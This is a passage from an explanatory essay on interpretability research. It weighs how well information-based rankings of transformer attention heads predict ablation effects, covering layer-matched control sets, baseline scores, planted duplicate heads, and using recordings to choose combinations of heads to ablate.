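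Whether a ranking appears to match the effects of interventions can depend on the choice of controls. Li and colleagues compared their selected heads with random sets of the same size from the same layers. On a separate task in ordinary language, removing eight selected heads lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, against 0.8 for the random sets. Sometimes a layer-matched control set has to overlap with the selected heads. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports that removing 443 of a model's 1,024 heads reduced its ability to exploit repeated text by 97.1%. Removing a control set of the same size reduced it by 2.9%, and removing one matched by layer reduced it by 90.5%. The layer-matched set shared 222 heads with the original group, because too few other heads remained in those layers. Smaller groups, or comparisons between individual heads in one layer, avoid this problem.

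Directed information would also have to beat simpler scores such as weight size, activation variance, correlation, mutual information and the gradient approximation. Without these comparisons, a positive result might show only that large weights matter, as could be the case for the pruning study.

Finally, the experimenters could plant components whose influence they know, such as an exact copy of an attention head with the copy's outgoing weights set to zero. As with the identical neurons discussed earlier, no estimator could tell the copy from the original, so the measure's usefulness depends partly on how often trained networks contain near-copies. If the information-based rankings match the effects of interventions well except on the planted heads, near-copies may be rare enough for the measure to be useful.

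### Where recordings could still help

Venkatesh and colleagues proposed their measure with brains in mind and used artificial networks as a stand-in. In a brain, each intervention takes time, may be irreversible and usually reaches only a few sites. Using recordings to narrow hundreds of sites down to ten would therefore be valuable, even if the ten were ranked in the wrong order. The same applies to an artificial system that an analyst can only observe, for example when a company supplies saved activations but not the model.

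Screening single components is a weak reason to use directed information when researchers have full access to a network, because they can test each component by removing it. Venkatesh and colleagues' analysis of synthetic data, including training and pruning, took more than 11 hours with classifier-based estimates, although each network had only 15 connections. Testing those connections by removing them one at a time takes 15 runs of the network.

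Information-based rankings are more useful for choosing combinations of heads to ablate. A model with 1,000 heads has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three, too many to ablate one by one on a useful amount of text. Heads that provide nearly the same information about a later component are good candidates to remove together, because each may be able to replace the other. Researchers could look for such groups in recorded activations and then test them by ablation. This search might find counterweights and active duplicates, but it would still miss fully dormant backups.
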